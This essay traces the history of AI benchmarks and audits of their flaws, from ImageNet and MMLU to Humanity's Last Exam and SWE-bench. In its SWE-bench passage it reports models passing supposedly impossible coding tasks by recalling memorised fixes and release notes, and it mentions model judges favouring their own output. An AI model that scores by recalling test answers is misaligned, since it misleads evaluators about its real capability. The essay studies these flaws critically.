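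One researcher complained that the new regime was "like being in first grade again". *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) retells the linguist Mark Liberman's account, in which people who had objected to the tests then began testing their own systems as often as possible and found it addictive. Campolo connects the case to the historian Theodore Porter's argument that experts adopt numerical standards when outsiders distrust them. Porter's argument fits the evidence well, since Sears and Wayne wanted accountability and seem to have chosen word accuracy because a funder could check it. Nothing suggests that they saw it as a theory of what understanding speech involves.

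Researchers still disagree about whether the change was for the better. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 people who work on language technology. Senior academics remembered DARPA's "patient money" and a small community in which a demonstration succeeded if no machine had done it before. One contrasted this with DARPA under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, whose attitude was "show me the metrics". Some interviewees regretted the loss of support for ideas that did not score well immediately, including neural networks, which they said were out of favor until 2011. Others said shared tests brought people together and helped the field give up elegant methods that did not work.

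Nostalgia for the earlier period may be misplaced. Koch and Peterson quote the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, who recalled that outsiders saw the agency's funding as highly political, with an "out" group and an "in" group that included students of a few famous professors. A public contest gave an unknown laboratory a better chance than a meeting where everybody knew each other. The interviews are also stronger evidence of how researchers felt about benchmarks than of what benchmarks caused. Neural networks had other problems in those years, above all slow computers and small datasets.

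### A million dollars for predicting stars

By 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, could not make its recommendation system much better, so it offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its accuracy by 10 per cent. Orr and Kang report that the company released 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part. A public leaderboard showed how each team was doing, and Netflix kept a second test set private so that nobody could tune a system to it.

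Accuracy here meant a low root-mean-square error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - r_i)^2}$$

For each of n ratings, p is the predicted number of stars and r is the number the customer gave. Because the differences are squared, one prediction that is wrong by two stars adds as much to the total as four that are wrong by one. The error does not depend on the order in which the system would recommend the films. Suppose a customer would give one film five stars and another four. A system that predicts four and three ranks them correctly but has an error of 1. A system that predicts 4.4 and 4.5 ranks them in the wrong order, yet its error is only about 0.55. The metric also gives the same weight to a film near the top of a customer's list as to one that Netflix would never suggest.

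A team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos passed the 10 per cent mark in June 2009 and won the money. Netflix never put the team's system, which combined 104 algorithms, into service. The company's engineers said the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of installing it. The task had also changed. Netflix had started streaming in 2007 and could now see when people paused a film, gave up on it or went straight to another, so it cared more about what they would watch than how many stars they would award.

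Star ratings were a sensible thing to predict in 2006, because Netflix posted discs to its customers and had little other evidence of what they enjoyed. The design therefore reflects the data Netflix had more than its view of good taste. The leaderboard did not record how much a system would cost to run, and neither the organisers nor the contestants had a reason to care about that until somebody had to pay for it.

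### A picture for every noun

Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet in 2007 because progress in computer vision was slow. Researchers were still designing by hand the components that detect edges, corners and other visual patterns, and she thought a much larger set of images would help automate the work. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) describes how she met Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on WordNet, which arranges words in a hierarchy, so that "chair" comes under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". Fellbaum's group had wanted to attach one picture to every word but had found the job too big. Li took over the name and the idea, and decided to collect hundreds of pictures for each noun.

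Senior colleagues advised Li against the project, and funding agencies rejected her proposals. She and her students typed WordNet's terms into search engines and downloaded the images, using technical tricks to get round websites' defences against copying. They then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the piecework site that ETHICS also used, to check whether each picture matched its term. Li later called the site a "godsend". Koch and Peterson note that it let researchers pay below the minimum wage, which some have since regretted, and that a university team could not otherwise have afforded the project.

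Deng (2009), the paper that introduced ImageNet, reports 3.2 million images and a plan for about 50 million. The collection eventually reached 14 million, in some 20,000 categories. Orr and Kang quote its makers' ambition to "map out the entire world of objects". Li's slides, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (2010), gave the project two goals, "a dataset" and "a knowledge ontology", an organised scheme of what exists. The slides are good evidence of her intentions because she wrote them two years before ImageNet became famous and could not have adjusted them to fit its success.

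Each of the team's three shortcuts had a hidden limitation. WordNet supplied a ready-made list of categories, but they were English nouns and included offensive labels for people. Search engines supplied pictures at almost no cost, but only ones that people had put online and that the engines ranked highly. The workers supplied judgements quickly, but their job was to confirm or reject a category that somebody else had chosen. ImageNet's size reflects a value, Li's ambition, but its particular categories and pictures owe more to what was available in 2007.

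Few people noticed ImageNet at first, although the team gave away branded pens and key rings at a conference in Miami Beach. To attract more users, the team launched an annual competition in 2010. Two years later, a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. ImageNet then became one of a handful of dominant datasets. According to Communications of the ACM, Bernard Koch and others examined five years of papers on a website that tracks machine-learning research. They found that only eight datasets appeared more than 500 times and that most appeared in fewer than ten papers.

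### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson think that benchmarks helped create the conditions for a monoculture in AI, in which almost all researchers use the same approach. They interviewed 45 people, searched archives and traced five approaches to AI through 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018. Publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while publications on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

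Part of their explanation is that benchmarks reduced many scientific values to one, accuracy. Scientists normally also want a theory to be simple, economical and understandable. In the early days of machine learning, papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a program's accuracy against the number of examples it had studied, which showed which method learned most from little data. Over time researchers replaced these graphs with tables of final accuracy, in which a program that needed a million examples looked better than one that came close with a thousand. Hardt, a computer scientist who defends benchmarks, speaks of an "iron rule", which Freiesleben and Zezulka take to mean that a new algorithm must usually beat the best existing score to be taken seriously. The safest way to do that is to make small changes to the current best algorithm.

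After 2012, the most reliable way to improve a network was to make it bigger. AlexNet closely resembled a network from 1989 but had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. Large companies had the data and computers to keep building bigger networks, and they had little reason to risk trying anything else. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance" because it guaranteed improvement.

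The dates give some reason to doubt that benchmarks were the main cause. For 25 years after Wayne's first contest, researchers competed on accuracy and still worked on decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks. The monoculture emerged only when graphics chips and huge datasets gave one approach a decisive advantage. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this, and argue that peer review, theory and limited computing power had sustained the alternatives until then. Benchmarks look like a contributing cause whose effect became drastic once scale began to improve results.

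Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed blamed benchmarks for holding neural networks back, while Koch and Peterson blame them for making neural networks dominant. Both can be right, because a benchmark compares methods using the data and computers of the day and so favours whatever already works with them. This put neural networks at a disadvantage in 1995 and an advantage in 2015. In both years, the scores were a poor guide to how a neglected method might perform with ten times the resources.

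The field's trade-off was not obviously a bad one. When two prize-winning researchers complained in 2017 that deep learning had become "alchemy", the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun replied that preferring methods because one can theorise about them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Koch and Peterson consider it "unanswerable" whether a monoculture produces knowledge better than free exploration does, but they add that this one has brought AI closer to its founders' dream of general intelligence. Progress since 2021, when their history ends, has strengthened the case for the monoculture.

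### When scores fall and rankings hold

Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the usual objections, including the worry that researchers gradually fit their models to the test. Machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and used them thousands of times, although statistics textbooks recommend keeping a test set locked away. If everyone keeps whatever happens to do well on the same test images, some of the apparent progress should be luck.

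Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether this had happened. They made a new ImageNet test by following the original recipe as closely as possible. They took Flickr photos uploaded at around the same time as the originals, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions, and chose 10,000 images. Then they ran models from a decade of research on both tests. Every model did worse on the new test, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent, and the best model's from 82.9 to 72.2.

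The team split the difference between a model's error on the old test, S, and on the new one, S′, into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

L stands for an error rate, and D and D′ are the much larger populations of pictures from which the two tests came. The term with S and D measures how far researchers had tuned the model to the old test. The term with D and D′ measures how much harder the new kind of picture was. The rest is chance, which accounts for only about one point either way with 10,000 images.

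To separate tuning from difficulty, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost most, because their designers had had the longest time to adapt to the old pictures. The results followed a nearly straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Because the slope of 1.11 is greater than one, better models lost slightly less accuracy on the new pictures, and the best model's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 to 28.2 points. The team concluded that the new pictures were probably harder, although it could not rule out that some form of tuning had inflated every model's original score by the same amount.

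It then showed how easily a test's difficulty can change. At least ten workers had judged each picture, and the team built three test sets, each with a different rule for how many workers had to select a picture.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers who selected a picture | Change in models' average accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the shares found in the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
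| Take only pictures that at least 70% selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most often selected in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three sets, and each selection rule sounds reasonable. But the choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks after AlexNet. Most readers of a headline about "human-level" vision would never have heard of such a rule. Worker agreement does not fully explain the results, because models did much worse on the matched set than on the original pictures, even though workers had selected both about equally often.

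The order of the models hardly changed. Some models with nearly equal scores switched places. For example, the first-place model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but they had been only 0.4 points apart. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a much bigger change. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as possible, using noisy material from the web, and trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

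This is a good answer to the charge that a decade of work on ImageNet taught researchers only about ImageNet. It also excuses some sloppy labelling. When labellers are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one label per item and cover more items, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. But Hardt's evidence barely addresses Koch and Peterson's complaint that accuracy crowded out other values, because the rankings that carry over from one dataset to another are still based on accuracy.

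A ranking is also of limited use to someone deciding whether a system is safe. Hanna and colleagues begin their history with Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the software made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. If a developer ranked ten such systems, the best one could still be dangerous, however stable the ranking.

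### Why language models are harder to rank

Hardt thinks language models have weakened his defence. Models competing on ImageNet all trained on the same pictures, whereas companies train language models on enormous collections of web text that outsiders cannot inspect. A model may beat a better one on a test because its training included similar questions. Hardt compares this to students who have prepared for an exam to different degrees. He proposes training every model on the same practice material just before the test, which requires access to the models and extra computing.

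Language models also attempt many tasks, so evaluators have to merge many rankings into one. Hardt treats this as a voting problem, with each task as a voter, and every voting rule has drawbacks. Suppose a benchmark orders models by average rank, and model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weak models join, finishing last on the two tasks A wins but between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, so B takes the lead with 1.67 even though neither A nor B has changed. Averaging raw scores would avoid this reversal but bring back the problem of weights. Hardt says that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive a combined ranking becomes to such irrelevant changes.

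His last worry is who will grade models once they are better than the people grading them. Developers already use model judges, but these tend to favour their own output. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a sample of reliable human labels. However, when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would. Evaluators would therefore still need at least half as many human labels as they would without a model judge, and people capable of producing them.

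### The history that did not happen

Hardt argues that anyone who accepts that AI has made real progress must accept that benchmarks have "in some sense, worked". The statistician David Donoho, whom Campolo quotes, makes the stronger claim that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the common task framework systematically. Both arguments start from the successes, but a field can run a contest only if it has a task with clear answers and enough data, and such tasks may be easier for machines with or without a contest.

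Koch and Peterson describe prediction contests in two fields. Biologists had long run a contest every other year to predict the shapes of proteins, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold effectively solved that task after entering twice. In 2017 a group of social scientists set up a similar contest using data about families, but the machine-learning models of the time could not overcome the sparseness of the data, so a shared test was evidently not enough to ensure success. Koch and Peterson also say that although biologists can now predict what shape a protein ends up with, they are no closer to knowing how it folds.

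Historians also sometimes disagree about the order of causes. Quanta's introduction to the interview with Hardt says that the 1987 speech contest helped to bring on an "AI winter", when interest and funding dried up. Koch and Peterson say that the winter had already begun and that the contest was DARPA's response to it. Letters, slides and grant records can settle what Highleyman, Wayne or Li wanted and show which alternatives were considered, such as Fellbaum's one picture per word. They are much less useful for showing what a different choice would have led to.

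The ImageNot experiment comes closest to testing how this history could have gone differently, because it tests whether the same designs would have won on other data. But all of those designs come from years when researchers were already competing on ImageNet. If Li had given up on her proposal when her grant applications failed, researchers might have invented different designs in those years, and the experiment can't include designs that were never invented.

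## Audits of test questions and answer keys

Letters and grant records can explain why people chose a test's items, but checking whether the answers are right requires an audit. Auditors usually draw a random sample of questions, have experts work through them, and investigate every disagreement with the answer key. If the experts find 30 faulty questions among 200, the error rate for the whole test is about 15 per cent, give or take five percentage points.

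Expert time is expensive, so auditors often use a program to flag suspicious items first. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. Their program flagged labels to which a trained model gave a low probability, and workers on Mechanical Turk checked the flagged labels. The workers confirmed that about half were wrong. The team estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in a test set were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15 per cent in MNIST to about 10 per cent in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. The true rates are probably higher, because the workers did not check the items the program had not flagged.

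Another way to find suspicious questions is to look at which models get them right. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better than models that do badly. A standard statistic from educational testing measures this:

$$r_j = \text{corr}\left(x_{ij},\; T_i - x_{ij}\right)$$

Here x is 1 if model i gets question j right and 0 otherwise, and T is the model's total score. If r is negative, weaker models are more likely than stronger ones to get the question right, which may mean the answer key is wrong.

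*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Stanford University, applies statistical methods to nine benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), the researchers flagged statistically outlying questions, asked a language model to explain what might be wrong with them, and left the decision to human reviewers. The reviewers found evident flaws in up to 84 per cent of the flagged questions. For one question, the answer key was "$5", and the scoring program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". After one benchmark was revised, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top.

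Stanford HAI also says that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid. The paper gives a similar figure, about 5 per cent, but for the share of invalid questions in a single benchmark, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and credits it to an earlier study. The 84 per cent is the share of flagged questions that had flaws, and a method can do well by that measure while missing most of the flawed questions. If every model has learned the same mistake from the same web pages, the method will not flag a question with that mistake in its key.

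### How a perfect model can lose

Suppose 6 per cent of an answer key is wrong. A model's score is then

$$\text{score} = (1 - e)\,a + e\,m$$

where e is the share of questions with a wrong key, a is the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m is how often it gives the key's wrong answer on the faulty ones. A model that always gives the true answer has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 94. Now take a model that gets 96 per cent of the sound questions right and reproduces 90 per cent of the key's errors. It scores 90.2 + 5.4 = 95.6 and wins, although it answers at least 9 per cent of all the questions incorrectly. With the same accuracy on sound questions, it would take the lead as soon as it reproduced about 63 per cent of the errors.

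Random errors do much less damage. If 6 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, no model can learn to predict the errors, so m is low for all of them. Every model's score drops, and a ten-point gap between two models shrinks to about 9.4 points. Their order should hold unless they were very close. This is why Hardt can tolerate sloppy labels when he only wants a ranking. Systematic errors are worse because a model can learn them, either by seeing the test or by training on data the same people labelled in the same way.

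Some of ImageNet's errors are of this kind. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes a category called "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat. The Mechanical Turk workers who confirmed the labels saw no alternative labels, and they accepted many pictures of tigers. When Kisel and colleagues ran an independent model on the category's training pictures, it classified 24 per cent as tigers and 57 per cent as tabby cats, which have their own category. Tigers also make up a significant part of the category in the validation set, the 50,000 pictures that researchers normally use for testing. A model trained on ImageNet can therefore be marked correct for calling a tiger a tiger cat, while someone who correctly identified the tiger would be marked wrong.

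Northcutt and colleagues found signs that larger networks learn labelling errors more readily. The larger ResNet-50 normally beats ResNet-18 on ImageNet. But with corrected labels, ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50 if the originally mislabelled pictures made up six percentage points more of the test. The reversal is hypothetical because the actual test contains fewer such pictures, though it is hard to explain if the errors are purely random.

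Correcting the labels is also difficult. Kisel and colleagues compared the results of earlier attempts to relabel the validation set. They found that 57 per cent of the pictures had been checked by more than one study, but that the studies agreed on only 33 per cent of the whole set. Where the studies agreed, the original label was right nearly 94 per cent of the time. The other 6 per cent includes wrongly labelled pictures, ambiguous ones and ones that show several objects. The pictures on which everyone agreed are presumably the easy ones, so these problems are probably more common in the rest of the set.

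Some problems with ImageNet cannot be fixed by correcting individual labels. The "canoe" category contains mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. Of the 50 validation pictures labelled "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. These problems were probably unintended. Kisel and colleagues trace many of ImageNet's faults to WordNet's vague definitions and to the yes-or-no labelling task.

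### Items that should not be there

An item can have a correct label and still be unsuitable for a test. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) checked all 2,832 of ImageNet's person categories. The team included Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng, who had led the original project. Twelve graduate students flagged any label that was offensive in itself, such as a slur, or that might cause offence when misapplied, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. They flagged 1,593 categories, or 56 per cent, containing about 600,000 pictures.

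ImageNet's makers had tried to prevent this in 2009 by removing every category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "derogatory", but WordNet's editors had not put warnings on all of its insults. The makers evidently cared about the problem and trusted WordNet to solve it. The 56 per cent figure depends on a deliberately broad rule and on the judgement of 12 students in one department. Yang and colleagues describe offensiveness as subjective and changeable, and they invited the public to report more categories.

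The team found that only 158 of the 1,239 categories the students considered safe could be recognised by sight. A photograph does not show whether someone is a philanthropist, so a worker who confirms the label is guessing from clothes, age or skin colour. This problem seems more revealing than the slurs, because it follows directly from the ambition to illustrate every noun. It hardly affected the published scores, because the annual competition used 1,000 categories and the only people among them were scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. The team planned to delete all the unsafe categories and advised researchers to train only on the 158 visual ones.

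Language benchmarks have had similar audits. MMLU, once the standard test of a language model's knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had people recheck 100 questions from each subject and estimated that 6.49 per cent of all MMLU questions contain errors. The rate was much higher in virology, where 57 per cent of the questions they checked were faulty, so a model's virology score would have told a developer very little about whether it understood viruses. The team released the rechecked questions as MMLU-Redux.

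Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, looked for cultural bias in MMLU. They judged that 28 per cent of the questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9 per cent of those needing geographical knowledge concern North America or Europe. The answers to these questions may all be correct, but developers who use a translation of the test to measure how well a model works in Swahili, for example, are in large part measuring its knowledge of the West. Rankings changed when the team scored models only on the culturally sensitive questions. The new version covers 42 languages and labels which questions are culturally sensitive, so that developers can report scores on them separately.

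This skew perhaps reflects how MMLU's makers collected questions more than their opinion of other cultures. They used freely available online sources, including practice material for American exams, that already contained the bias. The people who later translated the test had a better opportunity to notice the bias.

### When only the hardest questions survive

By 2025 the leading models scored above 90 per cent on MMLU, which left little room for improvement if more than 6 per cent of its questions were faulty. Humanity's Last Exam was intended to be harder, and it included only questions that leading models failed. That filter keeps questions with wrong answer keys as well as hard ones, since a model can fail either kind.

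Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key, and the benchmark's makers discard every question on which the models' answers match the key. If the models get 80 per cent of the 950 sound questions right, 190 of those remain. If the models never give the key's wrong answers, all 50 faulty questions remain too. The filtering alone has raised the share of faulty questions from 5 per cent to 21 per cent. Better models would raise it further, because they would eliminate more of the sound questions.

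Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in 2026, the exam's makers and their contributors report more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, which produced about 13,000 questions for reviewers with graduate degrees. The makers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, but they did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, because many questions were too specialised. The incentive to defeat the models was therefore stronger than the check on whether contributors had done so fairly.

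In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tested one on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed errors. It then checked those questions using both human reviewers and AI. About 29 per cent had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its check.

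The exam's makers replied with a review of its biology, chemistry and health questions. They had audited samples from the whole exam before releasing it. The error rates depend on which questions the auditors reviewed and what they counted as an error.

| Audit | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | Conflict with published research | about 29% |
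| Exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert dissented | 25% |
| Exam's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Review by several experts | about 18% |
| Exam's makers, before release | Whole public set | Objections still standing after discussion with authors and organisers | 15.4% |

The makers defend the lower figures by arguing that a single reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles the answer. That is a good reason to use several reviewers. They also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so outsiders will not find them in the literature. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that every question on the exam has a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", because other experts cannot easily verify a result that only the contributor has seen. The makers have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they intend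 to keep correcting.

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues published a larger audit, *HLE-Verified*, which covered all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The repairs are not a count of wrong answers, because ten of the audit's 19 defect types concern the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong.

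Those gains should be treated with some caution, because the auditors work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete on the exam. They also used the answers of several AI models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but if models tend to share a misconception, this procedure could introduce it into the answer key. Zhai and colleagues repaired only questions in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences, where experts can settle disputes most reliably, and classed doubtful questions from other fields as uncertain. The certified questions alone therefore make a cleaner test, but probably a more heavily mathematical one.

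### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

The most consequential audit so far was of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark released in 2023. Its tasks are real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and has to write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. OpenAI, which used SWE-bench to track dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, worried that faulty tasks made models look less capable than they were.

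OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an audit in which 93 software developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people on each. They graded each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the bug report was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received even one grade of 2 or 3. In one typical case, the tests required the exact wording of a warning message, which the project's developers had settled in a discussion the model never saw. The audit removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks, and OpenAI selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing flawed tasks accounts for at least part of the gain.

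The developers filled in a form that had them grade whether tests were too strict, but tests that were too lenient came up only in a box for other comments. This fits OpenAI's stated fear of underestimating a dangerous model. It would equally suit a company that wanted to advertise a higher score, and the form doesn't show which motive mattered more.

SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model announcements. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026). At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required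 details that the task had not mentioned, such as a function called "get_annotation", and in 18.8 per cent they checked for features that the task had not requested. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other problems.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where flaws were most likely. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the 500. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6 per cent. The leading models were already close to that score, which is roughly the most an honest programmer could expect to get. Any model that scored higher must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

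A model can also pass a flawed test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the project's release notes, which mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for at least some tasks. As in the answer-key example, when tests reject correct work, a model with a good memory can outscore a better programmer.

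OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, mainly because it had found less contamination there. The next day a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. One task asked for a way to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied an address. Another set of tests required incorrect behavior. The project's developers had once mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark's makers had copied the tests from that time.

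OpenAI later audited the replacement too and reached a similar verdict in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the recommendation had lasted five months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions asked for a single space while the hidden test expected two.

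The estimate may still miss many lenient tests, because the filter looked for faulty tasks partly by studying models' failures, and a test that accepts bad work records no failure. Human reviewers named leniency as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, against 4.1 per cent for the AI agents, and they saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged. A 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, which commenters quote in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, found the same problem in τ-bench, an earlier benchmark for AI agents, which counted empty replies as successes. It found the opposite error in OSWorld, a test of computer use, where changes to websites had broken the scoring and lowered results on browser tasks by 28 per cent.

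OpenAI has not named a successor to SWE-bench Pro. It wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, because the tests in open-source projects were written to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can recalculate scores with the broken tasks excluded. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI released all of its reviewers' annotations. The older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, remains in use. The research group Epoch AI runs 484 of its 500 tasks and marks it "Flawed" on the page *SWE-bench Verified*.

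### Stereotypes about salmon

Tests for social bias are harder for an auditor to repair than programming tasks, where people broadly agree on what a working program is. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four bias tests, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. These two give a language model pairs of sentences, one of which is supposed to express a stereotype, and record which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. An unbiased model should favor the stereotype in half the pairs.

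Blodgett and colleagues examined the sentence pairs and found many that could not show whether a model prefers stereotypes. Some contained no recognisable stereotype, or one that harms nobody. Others changed several things at once, so a model's preference might have nothing to do with the social group, and some had spelling or grammatical mistakes in only one of the two sentences. The makers often had not clearly defined a stereotype, so auditors had no agreed standard for correcting a bad pair. Later tests used other approaches, such as BBQ's question-and-answer format.

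Careless questions usually lower a model's score on a mathematics exam, but in a test like this even random error makes a biased model look fairer, because meaningless pairs pull its score towards 50 per cent, the ideal result. Suppose a model picks the stereotype in 70 per cent of the meaningful pairs, but half of all the pairs are meaningless and it chooses at random on those. It would score 60 per cent overall and appear only half as biased as it is.

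## Surveys of what benchmarks cover and leave out

An audit can show that one bias test contains useless sentence pairs, but not whether other teams make the same mistake. To find out what is common, researchers have to read many benchmark papers, ask the same questions about each and count the answers. Three teams have recently done this for language-model benchmarks in general, safety benchmarks, and safety tests for AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as a browser or an email account.

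### 445 papers and one questionnaire

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discarded most of these because they did not introduce a suitable benchmark. Experts checked the remaining 522 and kept 445. In a trial on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini kept eight of the nine that people would have kept, so the survey probably missed some benchmarks, though nine papers are too few to estimate how many.

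The 29 experts filled in a questionnaire about each paper, covering the property the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claims. Of the papers, 78 per cent defined the property, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has several competing definitions or no clear one. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8 per cent of the sample, often had contested definitions because they test for things like harmlessness. Nobody has an uncontested definition of harmlessness, so using a contested one is not necessarily a fault, and stating it at least lets readers see what the score leaves out.

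The experts also found that makers relied entirely on convenience sampling (taking whatever data are easy to get) in 12.3 per cent of the papers, and partly in another 27 per cent. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on them is a poor measure of how it copes with large numbers. Because convenience influenced the choice of items in about two benchmarks in five, the contents of those benchmarks are weak evidence of what their makers thought important.

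Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Suppose two models answer 500 questions and score 73 and 70 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the margin of error on the difference is between five and six points, so the three-point lead could easily be luck. Benchmark makers can calculate a basic margin of error from results they already have, so habit is a more likely reason for leaving it out than expense, perhaps along with the wish to announce a winner.

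Some of the survey's own figures are shaky. Two experts independently read each of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues report how far they agreed beyond what guessing would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

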